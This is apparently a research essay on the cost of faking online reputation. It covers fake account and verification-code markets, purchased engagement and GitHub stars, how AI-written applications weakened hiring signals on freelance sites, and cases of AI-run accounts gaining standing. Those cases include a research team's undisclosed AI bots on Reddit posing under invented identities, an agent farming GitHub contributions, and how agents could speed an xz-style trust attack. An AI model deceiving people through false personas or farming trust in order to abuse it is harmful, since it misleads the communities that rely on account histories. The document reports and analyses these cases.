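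WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so a foreign number stands out. Verification codes for these two apps are also among the most expensive, averaging $1.02 and $0.89 worldwide, compared with $0.10 for X and Instagram and $0.11 for TikTok. The Jerusalem Post found on the index's website that a US number cost about $3 for WhatsApp and $0.08 for X. The country is the same, so SIM prices and ID rules can't explain the gap. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, suggested that messaging apps may vet new accounts more strictly.

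One SIM card can also receive codes for hundreds of platforms. Anton Dek, the index's co-lead, says vendors recover the cost of the card by selling codes for popular apps, then profit from codes for all the others. Because of this sharing, which Maleki and colleagues modelled, the price of a code for a small website is a poor guide to the cost of a SIM card.

Dek and colleagues looked at fake account prices on eight large platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, though the WhatsApp rise was only about 15 cents on the average price. The researchers found no link between elections and prices on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram, where a faker can register accounts in one country and use them in another. Higher demand is a more plausible cause than tighter checks, which messaging apps are unlikely to have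 introduced before each vote. The researchers suspect influence campaigns.

Some vendors' verification codes work far more often than others'. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, codes from one large vendor worked 21% of the time and codes from another over 90%. Dek attributes much of this difference to the type of number, because many platforms have learned to block the virtual numbers that businesses buy in bulk. If vendors kept the money for failed codes, verifying an account with 10-cent codes would cost 48 cents with the worse vendor and 11 cents with the better one.

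The market has changed since the study. Vendors stopped offering Russian numbers in September 2025, after Russia banned registration by third parties. SMS-Activate, one of the four vendors behind the published averages, closed that December, according to *The SMS-Activate Shutdown*, a blog post by its competitor verifysms.

### Engagement and the accounts behind it

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga has run six experiments since 2019 in which researchers buy fake engagement and watch how platforms respond. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports the latest, from September to November 2025. The researchers set up 28 accounts on seven platforms, published 126 posts on non-political subjects and bought engagement for them from commercial providers. For €252 they received 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares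 and 27,653 views, or about a quarter of a cent each on average. They identified 30,011 accounts that had delivered this engagement.

A separate test used advertisements. There €130 brought 206,234 views and 200 likes, and another €121 brought 17,442 fake comments.

The researchers also averaged the price of a ready-made account across three markets. The table shows these prices alongside the platforms' account removals. The column for surviving accounts is calculated from their figures by dividing the price by the share of accounts still online after five weeks.

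| Platform | Price of an account (euro cents) | Accounts removed after five weeks | Price per surviving account (euro cents) | Engagement left after four weeks, 2024 | Engagement left after four weeks, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | about 1,790 | 99.3% | 70.4% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 26 | not tested | 100% |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 14 | 93.5% | 79.4% |
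| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 7.5 | 99.9% | 68.1% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 15 | 78.7% | 56.2% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 7.2 | 61.9% | 43.4% |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 1.0 | 98.6% | 84.0% |

For TikTok in 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give 68.1% in their table but 83.1% in their text. The price per surviving account is a rough estimate, because the removal rates are for accounts that had just delivered spam, and less active accounts probably last longer.

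An account on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, costs 55 times as much as one on X and about 90 times as much as one on Instagram. VKontakte only lets people register through its mobile app, and its account price rose more than any other platform's after 2024. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues interpret high account prices partly as a sign of stronger defences, and VKontakte's removal rate is consistent with this. They can't tell what caused the price rise, but it is consistent with wider efforts to strengthen digital control. Russia banned third-party registration at about the same time, which may have contributed.

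Fake accounts on X and Instagram both cost about a cent, but X removed 82% of them and Instagram 22%. Someone who needs accounts to last five weeks would therefore pay about seven times as much on X. A standard basket of likes, comments, views and followers also costs more on X than on any of the other platforms, which is consistent with sellers passing on the cost of replacing accounts. A platform where new accounts are cheap can therefore still be expensive to stay on, because the price of a new account reflects only how hard it is to get in.

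Accounts on X and Instagram sell for less than the average price of the phone verification code needed to open one. Codes for both platforms average $0.10, the same as the average for a British number, which Min converts to €0.086 in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds*. Sellers must be finding codes well below the average price, using one number for several accounts, or avoiding the phone check. Maleki and colleagues noticed the same gap in the 2014 prices of Google accounts.

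Deleting a fake account doesn't always remove its likes and comments. VKontakte deleted 96% of the accounts, but 70% of the engagement was still there after four weeks. On Bluesky, all of the engagement remained. A buyer who only wants a high like or comment count on a post therefore loses little when the accounts behind it disappear.

Platforms removed 50.4% of the accounts on average, up from about 20% in 2021, 14% in 2022 and 13% in 2024. Sellers also took longer to deliver, with 76.5% of orders arriving within 72 hours, compared with about 96% the year before. But when the researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts, no platform removed more than a quarter of them, and X removed 2.5%.

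Many buyers pay these prices. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit traced some of the researchers' payments and found that one apparently Russian provider had received about $265,000 at a single cryptocurrency address in 26 months. Providers use several addresses, so this is only part of its income.

The accounts bought in the experiment were ordinary spam bots. Cyabra, a company that analyses fake accounts, compared them with newer fake accounts that use generated text to join real conversations under posts by journalists and influencers. The price list includes no accounts like these, so it probably understates what a convincing fake costs.

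### Accounts with a past

Prices for older accounts come mostly from sellers' advertisements, so they are the sellers' claims about what an account is worth. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026), a survey by a security company, found a website asking $9 for a new X account and $20 for an old one, or $40 for five new accounts and $95 for five old ones. The premium for age is $11 per account either way. The $9 price for a new account is several hundred times the 1.3 cents in the NATO researchers' figures, with no obvious difference in quality to justify it. Some of these websites may be charging whatever an uninformed buyer will pay.

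The higher price of older accounts may also have little to do with the cost of waiting. DomainTools believes that many established accounts are stolen from their users, and it considers the sale of old Reddit accounts with high karma (points that other users award) near-certain evidence of theft. If that's right, the account's history is real but was built up by the original user, and the seller's cost is that of stealing the account.

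Accounts on GitHub, the website where most open-source software is developed, are also for sale. *how to ruin all of package management* (2025) puts the price of one with achievements and a history at up to $5,000.

Accounts with an audience cost more than accounts that are merely old. Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024) collected 38,253 listings from eleven marketplaces between February and June 2024 for *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*. Asking prices totaled more than $64 million. The median price was $157 and the mean about $1,700, so a small number of expensive accounts make up most of the total.

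Most accounts listed for sale may never find a buyer. *Chameleon Channels* (Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin, 2025) tracked the marketplace Fameswap from October 2024 to March 2025. Its 25,404 listings had a combined asking price of $366.7 million, but disclosed sales came to $1.16 million, or about 0.3% of that. Undisclosed sales would raise the share, but the asking prices are a poor guide to what people pay.

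Cuevas and colleagues also tracked YouTube channels after they went on sale, using the identifier that each channel keeps even when its name and content change. One channel for entertaining facts, with 1.19 million subscribers, became a political news channel with no trace of its old identity. Of the sold channels they observed, 53% went on to publish material on topics that YouTube regulates because of the potential for harm, such as finance and politics. Most kept their accounts, and they tended to gain subscribers.

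In a separate sample of about 1.4 million channels, the study estimates that 0.25% changed identity in this way within three months, but it didn't establish how many of those had been sold. Still, the person running an old channel with a large following may not be the one who built it.

### Fake GitHub stars

GitHub users can star a project to show they like it, and developers use star counts to choose software. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred a project and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within 30 days of each other. The latest version, from 2026, found six million suspected fake stars. Keeping only projects with a sharp spike in such stars left 18,617 projects and 301,000 accounts.

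The stars are only suspected fakes, since nobody outside GitHub can see who controls an account. But the method found 81% of the projects in a known malware campaign, and by January 2025 about 90% of the projects it flagged had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a comparison sample. The problem grew quickly in 2024, and in July 16.7% of the projects that gained at least 50 stars had signs of a fake campaign.

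That month, He and colleagues found seven sellers asking between $0.10 and $1.62 per star. The more expensive stars may last longer. Saxena describes a 2023 test in which the software company Dagster bought 100 stars at €0.85 each and 1,000 stars for $64 in total. A month later, all of the expensive stars remained, compared with about 75% of the cheap ones. Each surviving cheap star cost about 8.5 cents, roughly a tenth of the price of the others, so a buyer who cares only about the count after a month has no reason to pay more.

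Fake stars don't seem to help honest-looking projects much. In He and colleagues' statistical model, a project with 1% more fake stars in one month gained 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after, then slightly fewer after that. By comparison, a project with 1% more real stars gained 0.36% more real stars the next month. These are correlations, and a weak project may both buy stars and fail to attract users.

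Most buyers probably had shorter-term aims. Of the flagged projects, 84% were active for less than ten days, and judging by their names, most of the deleted ones appear to have been malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools. At 10 cents a star, 100 stars cost $10, which a thief can recover from a single victim before GitHub reacts.

The accounts that gave the stars rarely did anything else. Reporting problems, submitting code and commenting are considerably harder to fake, according to He and colleagues. About 15% of the accounts had more realistic histories with code of their own, and the researchers couldn't always tell from the profiles whether these accounts were real. Their data end in 2024, and agents have since made all of these activities much easier to produce.

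### Which costs the prices reflect

Most of these prices reflect the cost of getting an identity. That cost makes up nearly all of the price of a phone verification code, and the price of a ready-made account depends mainly on how hard it is to register on the platform. An AI agent's identity on a public blockchain needs no phone number, so forging its rating avoids this cost.

Content adds little to the cost of fake engagement. In the NATO centre's 2022 round, €10 bought either 10,000 likes or 200 comments, so a comment cost 5 cents, fifty times as much as a like. In the 2025 advertising test, comments cost about 0.7 cents each. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, partly because Instagram received more than three times as many comments as the researchers had ordered. But a lower price would be expected, since Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that €10 also pays for thousands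 of generated images or hundreds of short videos.

The $11 premium for an old X account reflects its age, if anyone pays it. The effect of age is harder to isolate in the price of an account with an audience, because the buyer also pays for the followers and any effort spent attracting them. Both prices may include the cost of stealing the accounts.

A star or a follower is supposed to be another person's word. It sells for cents because the person giving it has nothing to lose and often doesn't exist. The price in Japan may be $4.93 partly because a real person has to show photo ID, but one person who shows it once can support accounts on hundreds of platforms.

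None of these accounts comes with a deposit, so their prices include no money at risk. An account with a refundable $500 deposit should sell for close to $500 or more, however little its history cost to produce, because its owner would do better to wait and withdraw the money than to sell for much less.

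## What happened in hiring when writing became nearly free

The best evidence on how people react when a signal they rely on becomes easy to produce comes from freelance websites. A client posts a job, and strangers apply with a price and a short written pitch, which took some effort to write before language models. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and in April 2023 Freelancer.com, one of the largest of these sites, added a button that writes the pitch. The site also records whom each client hired and how many stars the client gave the finished work. Most other settings lack a clear date for the change, a record of who was chosen, or a rating of the result. For example, nobody records which strangers an open-source maintainer considered trusting and turned away.

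*Making Talk Cheap*, by the economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert, uses these records to study 2.7 million applications for 61,000 small programming jobs. Clients posted the jobs between January 2021 and July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250. More than 99.9% of the applications came from people who had never worked for that client. Clients could see each applicant's price, pitch, country, ratings, reviews and completion rate. Galdin says in Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that clients receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so even a little information beyond the price is valuable.

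### What clients would pay for a tailored application

Galdin and Silbert had a language model compare each application with the job description and answer nine questions, scoring each answer 0, 1 or 2. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the applicant had read the details and understood the goal, and four were about general qualities such as clear English and relevant experience. Tailoring counted double, and the total ran from 0 to 18. An application that was more than 96% identical to another by the same person got no points for tailoring. On a small sample, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

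The study measured effort as the time between opening the job page and applying. Before ChatGPT, applicants averaged a minute and a half, enough to read a short job description and write about 90 words. Even so, clients could learn something from the pitch, apparently because good applicants found that time more worthwhile than weaker ones did.

The table compares the period before ChatGPT with the last four months of the data. A standard deviation is a typical gap between an applicant and the average.

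| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score (0 to 18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that would help an applicant as much as a score one standard deviation higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Price cut that would help as much as a reputation one standard deviation higher | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Extra chance of finishing the job with five stars, per point of score | 1.7 percentage points | none |

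The first price comparison understates the change, because scores were also more spread out by 2024. The value of each additional point fell from about $9 to about $3. Clients could still tell applications apart, but had less reason to care about the differences.

Before ChatGPT, an application that scored three points higher had a 30% to 40% better chance of success with clients. That advantage began to shrink soon after ChatGPT's release and was down to about 10% after Freelancer.com introduced its button. Average scores had been stable until the button appeared, then jumped that month.

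Clients were right to lose interest in the effort an application showed. Among the 8,185 hires from the earlier period for which Galdin and Silbert could measure effort, a higher effort score predicted a five-star rating, even after they controlled for price, country and reputation. Among 1,659 later hires it did not, and although that sample is much smaller, it is large enough to rule out an effect of the earlier size. Clients rate only the people they hire, and someone hired despite a weak application probably had some other strength, which would make the earlier link look weaker than it was.

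The time an applicant spent still predicted good work. Applicants who spent twice as long were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to get a five-star rating before ChatGPT, and 3.2 points more likely afterwards. But clients can't see how long an applicant spent, and they could no longer infer it from the text, because the site's button had reversed the link between effort and score.

One earlier result seems to contradict this account. In an experiment by Wiles and co-authors, described in *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), some freelancers were given a tool that mostly corrected spelling and grammar. Clients hired more of them and were no less satisfied with the work. If good writing had been a signal of ability, helping weak writers should have disappointed clients. Galdin and Silbert's scores suggest an explanation. Before ChatGPT, clients valued tailoring, but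 the value they placed on general qualities such as clean English was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A spelling checker makes an application easier to read but doesn't make it look more tailored to the job.

### Who gets the job when the signal is gone

Language models also changed the work itself and the jobs that clients wanted done, so comparing hiring before and after ChatGPT can't isolate the effect of losing the signal. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a version of Spence's model and fitted it to data from before ChatGPT. In the model, workers differ in ability and in the lowest price they would accept. Each chooses a price and how long to spend on the application, and abler workers find that effort easier. The client then picks whoever looks like the best deal.

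The data show how much an extra minute or a lower price improved a worker's chances of being hired. The model uses this to estimate the ability and costs that would make each worker's choice sensible. Someone who spends eight minutes on an application when most people spend one must expect the extra time to be worthwhile, and this is taken as a sign of ability. By this measure, clients valued a worker at the 80th percentile of ability $97 more than one at the 20th, on jobs that typically paid about $110. The correlation between ability and application score was 0.55.

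Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market without written applications, keeping everything else as it was before ChatGPT. In the simulation, clients hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The average winning price fell from $108.02 to $102.68. More able workers tended to have higher costs, and without a way to show why they charged more, they lost jobs to cheaper rivals. Able workers with the highest costs did worst, with 24% fewer hires. Clients were hardly worse off, because lower prices made up for weaker work. Total gains fell by 4% for workers and by about 1% for the market as a whole.

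These numbers come from a simulated market, and they depend on treating time spent as evidence of ability. The simulation also removes the signal completely, but clients in 2024 still put some value on a tailored application.

Clients could look beyond the application to the rest of the profile, but in the model, a worker's reputation, country and speed in responding to the job explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. Reputation still has some use, because the 3% refers only to the kind of ability that a good application used to reveal. Clients also valued reputation separately from that ability, and other things being equal, they valued the workers with the best reputations about $87 more than newcomers.

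### A writing tool that only some applicants had

Cui and colleagues studied the Freelancer.com button. Only members on the more expensive subscription plans could use it. The site launched it without notice, and clients couldn't tell who had it. The researchers used difference-in-differences, comparing how outcomes changed for workers with the button and for workers without it. If outcomes for the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, any difference between the changes is the button's effect. The data cover 5.5 million applications for PHP programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. Of these, 2.5 million applications from 17,759 workers were suitable for this comparison.

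OpenAI released GPT-4 only five weeks before the button appeared, which complicates the comparison. The researchers had to assume that any effect of GPT-4 on the gap between the two groups had settled within a month.

They measured tailoring differently from Galdin and Silbert, by counting the words that an application shared with the job description and giving rarer words more weight. Using the button raised this measure by 1.36 standard deviations. People who had written generic applications gained most, and the best writers gained 27% less than the weakest. In the September 2025 draft, they estimated that using the button raised the chance of a callback (a private message from the client) by 3.56 percentage points from a base of about 7%. The estimate was only weakly significant, and the effect faded after two months. The abstract of the revised version from November 2026 doesn't mention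 the effect on callbacks. Because applicants compete for the same jobs, part of any gain for workers with the button may have been a loss for workers without it.

The effect on the whole market is better established. In the November 2026 version, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52% after the button arrived. The decline was immediate, and larger among experienced employers. In the 2025 draft, the link between tailoring and job offers weakened by 79%. Yet workers had used the button for only 17% of applications. Others may have used ChatGPT, but employers evidently discounted tailored applications well before most applicants had automated theirs.

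In the 2025 draft, over three quarters of the machine-written applications went out within a minute of the click. An extra three and a half minutes of editing was associated with a 0.31 percentage point higher chance of getting the job, compared with an average chance of 0.6%. The draft cautions that this may not be cause and effect, since people probably take more care over jobs that suit them.

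### When recruiters know who used AI

A randomised experiment separates the effect of AI writing tools from other changes happening at the same time. In *Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 137 students at two Dutch universities each wrote a cover letter for an entry-level job at one of four large companies in spring 2024. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT. Two recruiters from the company it was addressed to graded each letter without knowing about the two groups.

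ChatGPT improved the letters by 0.22 standard deviations on average, and weaker letters gained more. It did not measurably improve the writers' chances of an interview. The gains were in the opening and closing paragraphs, but recruiters based their decisions mainly on clarity and the section about motivation, neither of which clearly improved. ChatGPT cut the rate of grammatical errors by 39%, but it used longer words, which made the letters harder to read. The experiment had only 137 letters, so it could have missed a modest effect on interviews. The students also used GPT-3.5, a far weaker model than today's.

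In a second experiment, 401 recruiters found through an online survey platform each graded five of these letters. One group, asked which letters ChatGPT had helped to write, was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Another group knew which letters ChatGPT had helped to write. They didn't mark those letters down, but they gave higher grades to the best letters written without it and were more likely to want to interview their writers.

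Recruiters still valued a good letter when they could be sure it reflected the writer's own effort. When they can't be sure, they can only discount every letter a little, including the honest ones, as Wojtowicz and DeDeo expected. Abbas Nejad and colleagues estimate that the resulting worse matches between workers and firms reduce the market's total value by up to 0.8%. Like Galdin and Silbert's 1%, this figure comes from a model. Both losses are small because employers still fill the jobs, though with somewhat less suitable people. Cui and colleagues likewise found no change in the share of jobs that clients filled or workers completed.

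### Whether reviews or price took over

Reviews came to matter more on Freelancer.com. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the value of a better reputation rose by about two thirds, from $27.96 to $46.24. Cui and colleagues found in their 2025 draft that the link between a worker's rank on the site's review score and callbacks grew about 5% stronger, but the link with job offers did not. In their 2026 version, they also report a shift towards work histories.

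Some of this rise may have little to do with trust. The site lists applicants largely in order of that same score, and the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63 after ChatGPT's release. A client who faces twice as many applications and reads only the top of the list will hire more people with high scores, even if the client trusts reviews no more than before. Galdin and Silbert reduced this problem by counting only applications that the client had probably looked at, but they had to guess where each client stopped reading.

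It is less clear whether clients now rely more on price. In the simulation, they do when the signal is lost. In the Freelancer.com data, a dollar off the price helped an applicant about as much in 2024 as before ChatGPT. The lowest bidder won 24% of awarded jobs before ChatGPT and 16% after, but there were also twice as many bidders, so any one of them would win less often.

The evidence that price came to matter more in hiring is from Upwork, another large freelance site. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 workers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They used four kinds of information to predict how many contracts each worker would get in a quarter: the worker's self-description, education and past employment, reputation on the site, and hourly rate. They then split each prediction into the contributions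 of the four kinds of information. Finally, they compared how these contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in work that language models can largely do, such as translation, and in work where they can do little.

In the most exposed work, the contribution of reputation fell by 2.9% relative to unexposed work. The contribution of self-descriptions fell by 2.8% and that of education and employment by 2.4%, while that of price rose by 1.1%. The shift grew over time, and in the last four quarters the combined contribution of reputation, self-descriptions, and education and employment was down 10.1%, while that of price was up 1.8%. Siddiq and Zhang think clients expect AI to make different workers' output more alike, and so see less reason to pay extra for a better worker.

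The fall in reputation's contribution may not mean that clients trust reviews less, even though it seems to contradict the Freelancer.com results. The four contributions have to add up to predicted demand, and demand for the most exposed work fell by about 7%, so at least one had to shrink. Siddiq and Zhang's reputation data also include the titles of past contracts, which reveal a worker's trade. If clients simply ordered fewer translations, the model would predict fewer contracts for people with translation jobs in their history, and part of that drop would lower reputation's contribution. An hourly rate reveals much less about a person's trade, which could explain why price's contribution didn't fall.

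A second test is stronger evidence because it compares workers within the same line of work. Siddiq and Zhang split workers into halves by how much their profiles had contributed to their demand before ChatGPT. The stronger half's lead shrank by an extra 6.2% in the most exposed work, and by 10.3% in the last four quarters. Demand also moved from higher-priced to lower-priced workers. This shift was too small to be statistically reliable over the whole period, but reached 7.9% in the last four quarters. However, the measure relies on profiles and prices from March 2026, and the half with strong profiles is mostly workers who were already in high demand.

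Both sets of findings could be right. The Freelancer.com studies end in 2023 and 2024 and show how clients chose between applicants after written pitches stopped being informative. Upwork's data run to 2026, when AI could do far more of the work itself. If the result depends less on who does the job, a client can learn less about the next job from a record of good work, however hard that record was to fake. The record may still show that someone delivers on time and doesn't disappear with the advance. The Upwork data don't separate a record's value as evidence of quality from its value as evidence of reliability.

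### From application letters to account histories

An account history, unlike a letter, builds up over time. A worker on these sites can send another application in a minute, but gets another review only after a client has paid for a job and judged the result. A language model can help a worker finish more jobs, but each review still needs a client, which probably explains why clients could fall back on reviews. Account histories also remained informative. In Galdin and Silbert's data, a reputation score 0.1 higher went with a chance of a five-star rating that was about 5 percentage points higher before ChatGPT and about 4 points higher in 2024, a difference within the margin of error.

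The result covers only histories of paid work that customers have rated. A history of forum posts, comments or small code contributions consists mostly of text that its owner writes. For such histories, the evidence about letters may be the better guide, and it suggests that a signal can lose much of its value even when only a minority of people have automated it.

People who rely on account histories may be slower than freelance clients to notice fakes. Freelance clients hire for jobs that take hours or days, so they soon find out whether a promising application led to good work. The experienced ones reduced their reliance on applications the most. Someone who trusts a contributor to a software project may not learn for years whether that was a mistake, so a fake history would keep its value longer than a fake cover letter did.

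A shift to reviews is also hard on newcomers. After ChatGPT, the share of applications on Freelancer.com from people who had never won a job there rose from 12.5% to 20.7%. A careful application used to be a newcomer's main way to compete with people who had dozens of reviews. Without it, newcomers have to give up money to get a first job, for instance by working cheaply. Galdin and Silbert's model suggests that many already did. They estimated that over a quarter of workers had a negative cost of doing the job, meaning they would have paid to get it. They attribute this to the value of a first job for a worker's reputation, which their model leaves out. These losses resemble the dues that Friedman and Resnick expected newcomers to pay.

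Greater reliance on reviews also makes them more profitable to fake. At the earlier value, a worker with a reputation one standard deviation higher could have charged about $560 more in total across twenty jobs without hurting their chances of being hired. At the 2024 value, they could charge about $925 more. None of these studies checked whether the reviews were genuine. A worker can pose as a client, hire themselves for a small job and leave a review. They pay for the job and the site's fees, but get most of that money back as their own pay.

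## Reported cases of AI-run accounts that earned standing

The hiring studies didn't look for fake histories, so the evidence that AI can build one comes from individual cases. Cases can show that building a fake history is possible and how long it took, but not how common it is, because nobody can list the accounts that went undetected. In the three best-documented cases, nobody uncovered the deception by reading the account's history. One AI agent told a maintainer what it was, a team of researchers told a forum's moderators what they had done, and an engineer investigating slow logins came across a backdoor.

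### Kai Gritun

In February 2026 Nolan Lawson, who maintains the JavaScript database PouchDB, received an email from "Kai Gritun", which introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent and offered to work on his project. Lawson works for Socket, a company that sells protection against malicious open-source code, and Socket looked into the account behind the email.

The GitHub account was created on 1 February. Within days it had opened 103 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 95 projects. Maintainers had accepted 23 commits (individual changes) across 22 of those projects, nearly a quarter, and some of the others had yet to decide. The account's profile didn't mention that it was an AI agent, and Lawson knew only because of the email.

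The account also advertised paid help with setting up and running OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal AI agent. Socket interpreted all this as reputation farming, meaning activity meant to make an account look trustworthy. Socket profits when people worry about such activity, but it acknowledged that the contributions were harmless, had passed human review and had improved the software. Nobody has shown any malicious intent. A freelance programmer who fixes small bugs in well-known projects to attract customers does much the same.

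Reputation farming is older than AI agents. *OpenSSF Warns of Reputation Farming Leveraging Closed GitHub Issues and PRs* (Gooding, 2024) reported an alert about users who raised their apparent status without contributing anything, by interacting with discussions and pull requests that were already closed. Kai Gritun's record, by contrast, consisted of accepted code, which He and colleagues had considered much harder to fake than stars.

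Getting a patch accepted gives a contributor much less control over a project than commit access does, because a maintainer can read each patch before accepting it, while someone with commit access can change the code without asking.

### The xz Utils backdoor

The best-known contributor to win that kind of access and abuse it was a person or group using little or no AI. xz Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by the programmer Russ Cox, reconstructs how someone using the name Jia Tan took over much of its maintenance from Lasse Collin, who had run it for years as an unpaid hobby.

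| Date | Event | Months since first patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 October 2021 | Tan sends a first, harmless patch | 0 |
| 7 February 2022 | Collin accepts a patch from Tan | 3 |
| 19 May 2022 | Collin writes that Tan may get a bigger role | 7 |
| 30 December 2022 | Tan adds code directly, which requires commit access | 14 |
| 18 March 2023 | Tan publishes a release | 17 |
| 23 February 2024 | Tan adds the hidden backdoor | 28 |
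| 28 March 2024 | Andres Freund reports it to Linux distributors | 29 |

The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on affected machines without logging in. Freund found it when it had reached only test versions of the major Linux systems.

Collin began to trust Tan when Tan's visible record was still thin. By late April 2022 Collin had accepted four patches from Tan, and at the end of June he remarked that not much had happened in the repository yet. Tan was also helping him in private, while two other people sent emails complaining that he was slow and urging him to hand the project over. Collin replied that long-term mental health issues had limited how much he could do. Three weeks later he described Tan as practically a co-maintainer. Cox thinks the two complainers were probably invented, because their email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet.

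An AI agent could have written the patches and the emails in an afternoon. It could also have kept up the private correspondence, which probably took the attacker more time than the patches did. The clue Cox mentions would be weaker today, since an invented complainer can now have a fake history.

Much of the rest depended on Collin. Tan waited three months for a first accepted patch because Collin had little time, and writing code faster wouldn't have made Collin review it faster. Collin also had to become willing to share the project. AI might have made Tan more helpful and the complaints more numerous, but it's hard to say whether that would have brought Collin's decision forward by months or put him off. After gaining access, Tan waited 14 months before adding the backdoor. The attacker may have spent part of that time preparing, since Cox points to a change in June 2023 that later helped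 the backdoor work.

An agent can, however, wait to gain trust in many projects at once, just as one person can let many accounts age. Collin was treating Tan as a near co-maintainer five months before ChatGPT came out, so the attacker had apparently spent a skilled person's time on a single target. The effort required didn't protect the project, because access to a large share of the world's servers was worth far more. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* concluded that a patient attacker has a good chance of reaching a trusted position in many important projects. If agents do most of the work, the same approach becomes worthwhile against projects that would not have justified two years of a person's time.

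### The Reddit experiment

r/ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum with almost four million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A member who changes their mind awards the successful commenter a "delta". Readers also vote on comments, and the votes feed into the author's karma. Unlike a profile, both signals come from other people.

For several months, a team at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments in a Reddit community without telling its members or moderators. The bots' personas included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The moderators made the experiment public in late April 2025.

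*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own abstract, reports that the accounts commented on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. The team excluded posts that had since disappeared, which left 478. Comments from a model that saw only the post won a delta 17% of the time. The rate was 18% for a model that also received guesses about the poster's age, gender, politics and other traits, and 9% for a model the team had trained on the forum's successful comments. Ordinary members' direct replies won a delta about 3% of the time.

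The 3% includes careless replies, which makes the AI look better by comparison. The two better versions still ranked in the top 2% when compared with individual members. The abstract doesn't give separate results for comments that used an invented identity, so we can't tell from it how much the false life stories helped. A researcher checked every comment before it was posted, so the account wasn't fully automated.

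Published counts of the bots' success differ, mostly because they measure different things. The abstract reports more than 10,000 karma. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* quotes a later statement by the team reporting more than 20,000 upvotes and 137 deltas. If the three versions had equal shares of the 478 posts, those posts account for only about 70 deltas. The rest presumably came from posts the team had excluded, follow-up replies or later comments. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports more than 1,700 comments in total.

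That karma was spread across dozens of bots, so each earned a few hundred points on average. This isn't much by Reddit's standards, but the bots earned it in at most four months. According to the abstract, no member raised the suspicion that an AI had written the comments. This is weak evidence that nobody suspected it, since readers who did may have moved on without commenting.

The full results have not been published. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university told it in April 2025 that they would not be, and that the university was investigating. The article also quotes Reddit's top lawyer calling the experiment "improper and highly unethical". Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its ethics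 approval but gave the principal investigator a warning. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* reports that the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments and argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. Reddit removed the researchers' accounts.

### State-linked accounts

Governments and their contractors have stronger reasons to build false personas, and they don't admit to it. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) describes a network of 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts run by people in Iran who posed as American students, activists and graphic designers. They posted memes about US politics, some of them AI-generated, and about 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts.

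Followers are cheap to buy, so a follower count alone is weak evidence of real readers. In Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026), a Meta spokesperson called the operation's engagement "meaningful but limited." The operators also proposed joint posts to prominent politicians and news outlets, and none accepted. So the personas were good enough for people scrolling through memes, but not for people who had something to lose by being associated with them. An earlier Iranian network had about 41,000 Instagram followers but minimal engagement from real users, according to The Record.

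OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes ChatGPT users who wrote prompts in Chinese asking for posts in the voices of invented Americans. OpenAI thinks these users probably worked for a private technology company with Chinese provincial governments as clients.

All the influence networks in Meta's report used some generative AI, if only for profile photos. But Meta had not yet seen attackers use AI agents extensively at scale. It found these networks through how the accounts behaved, how they connected and which other accounts they were linked to. Followers see none of that, so an account's history can convince them even when it is obviously false to the platform.

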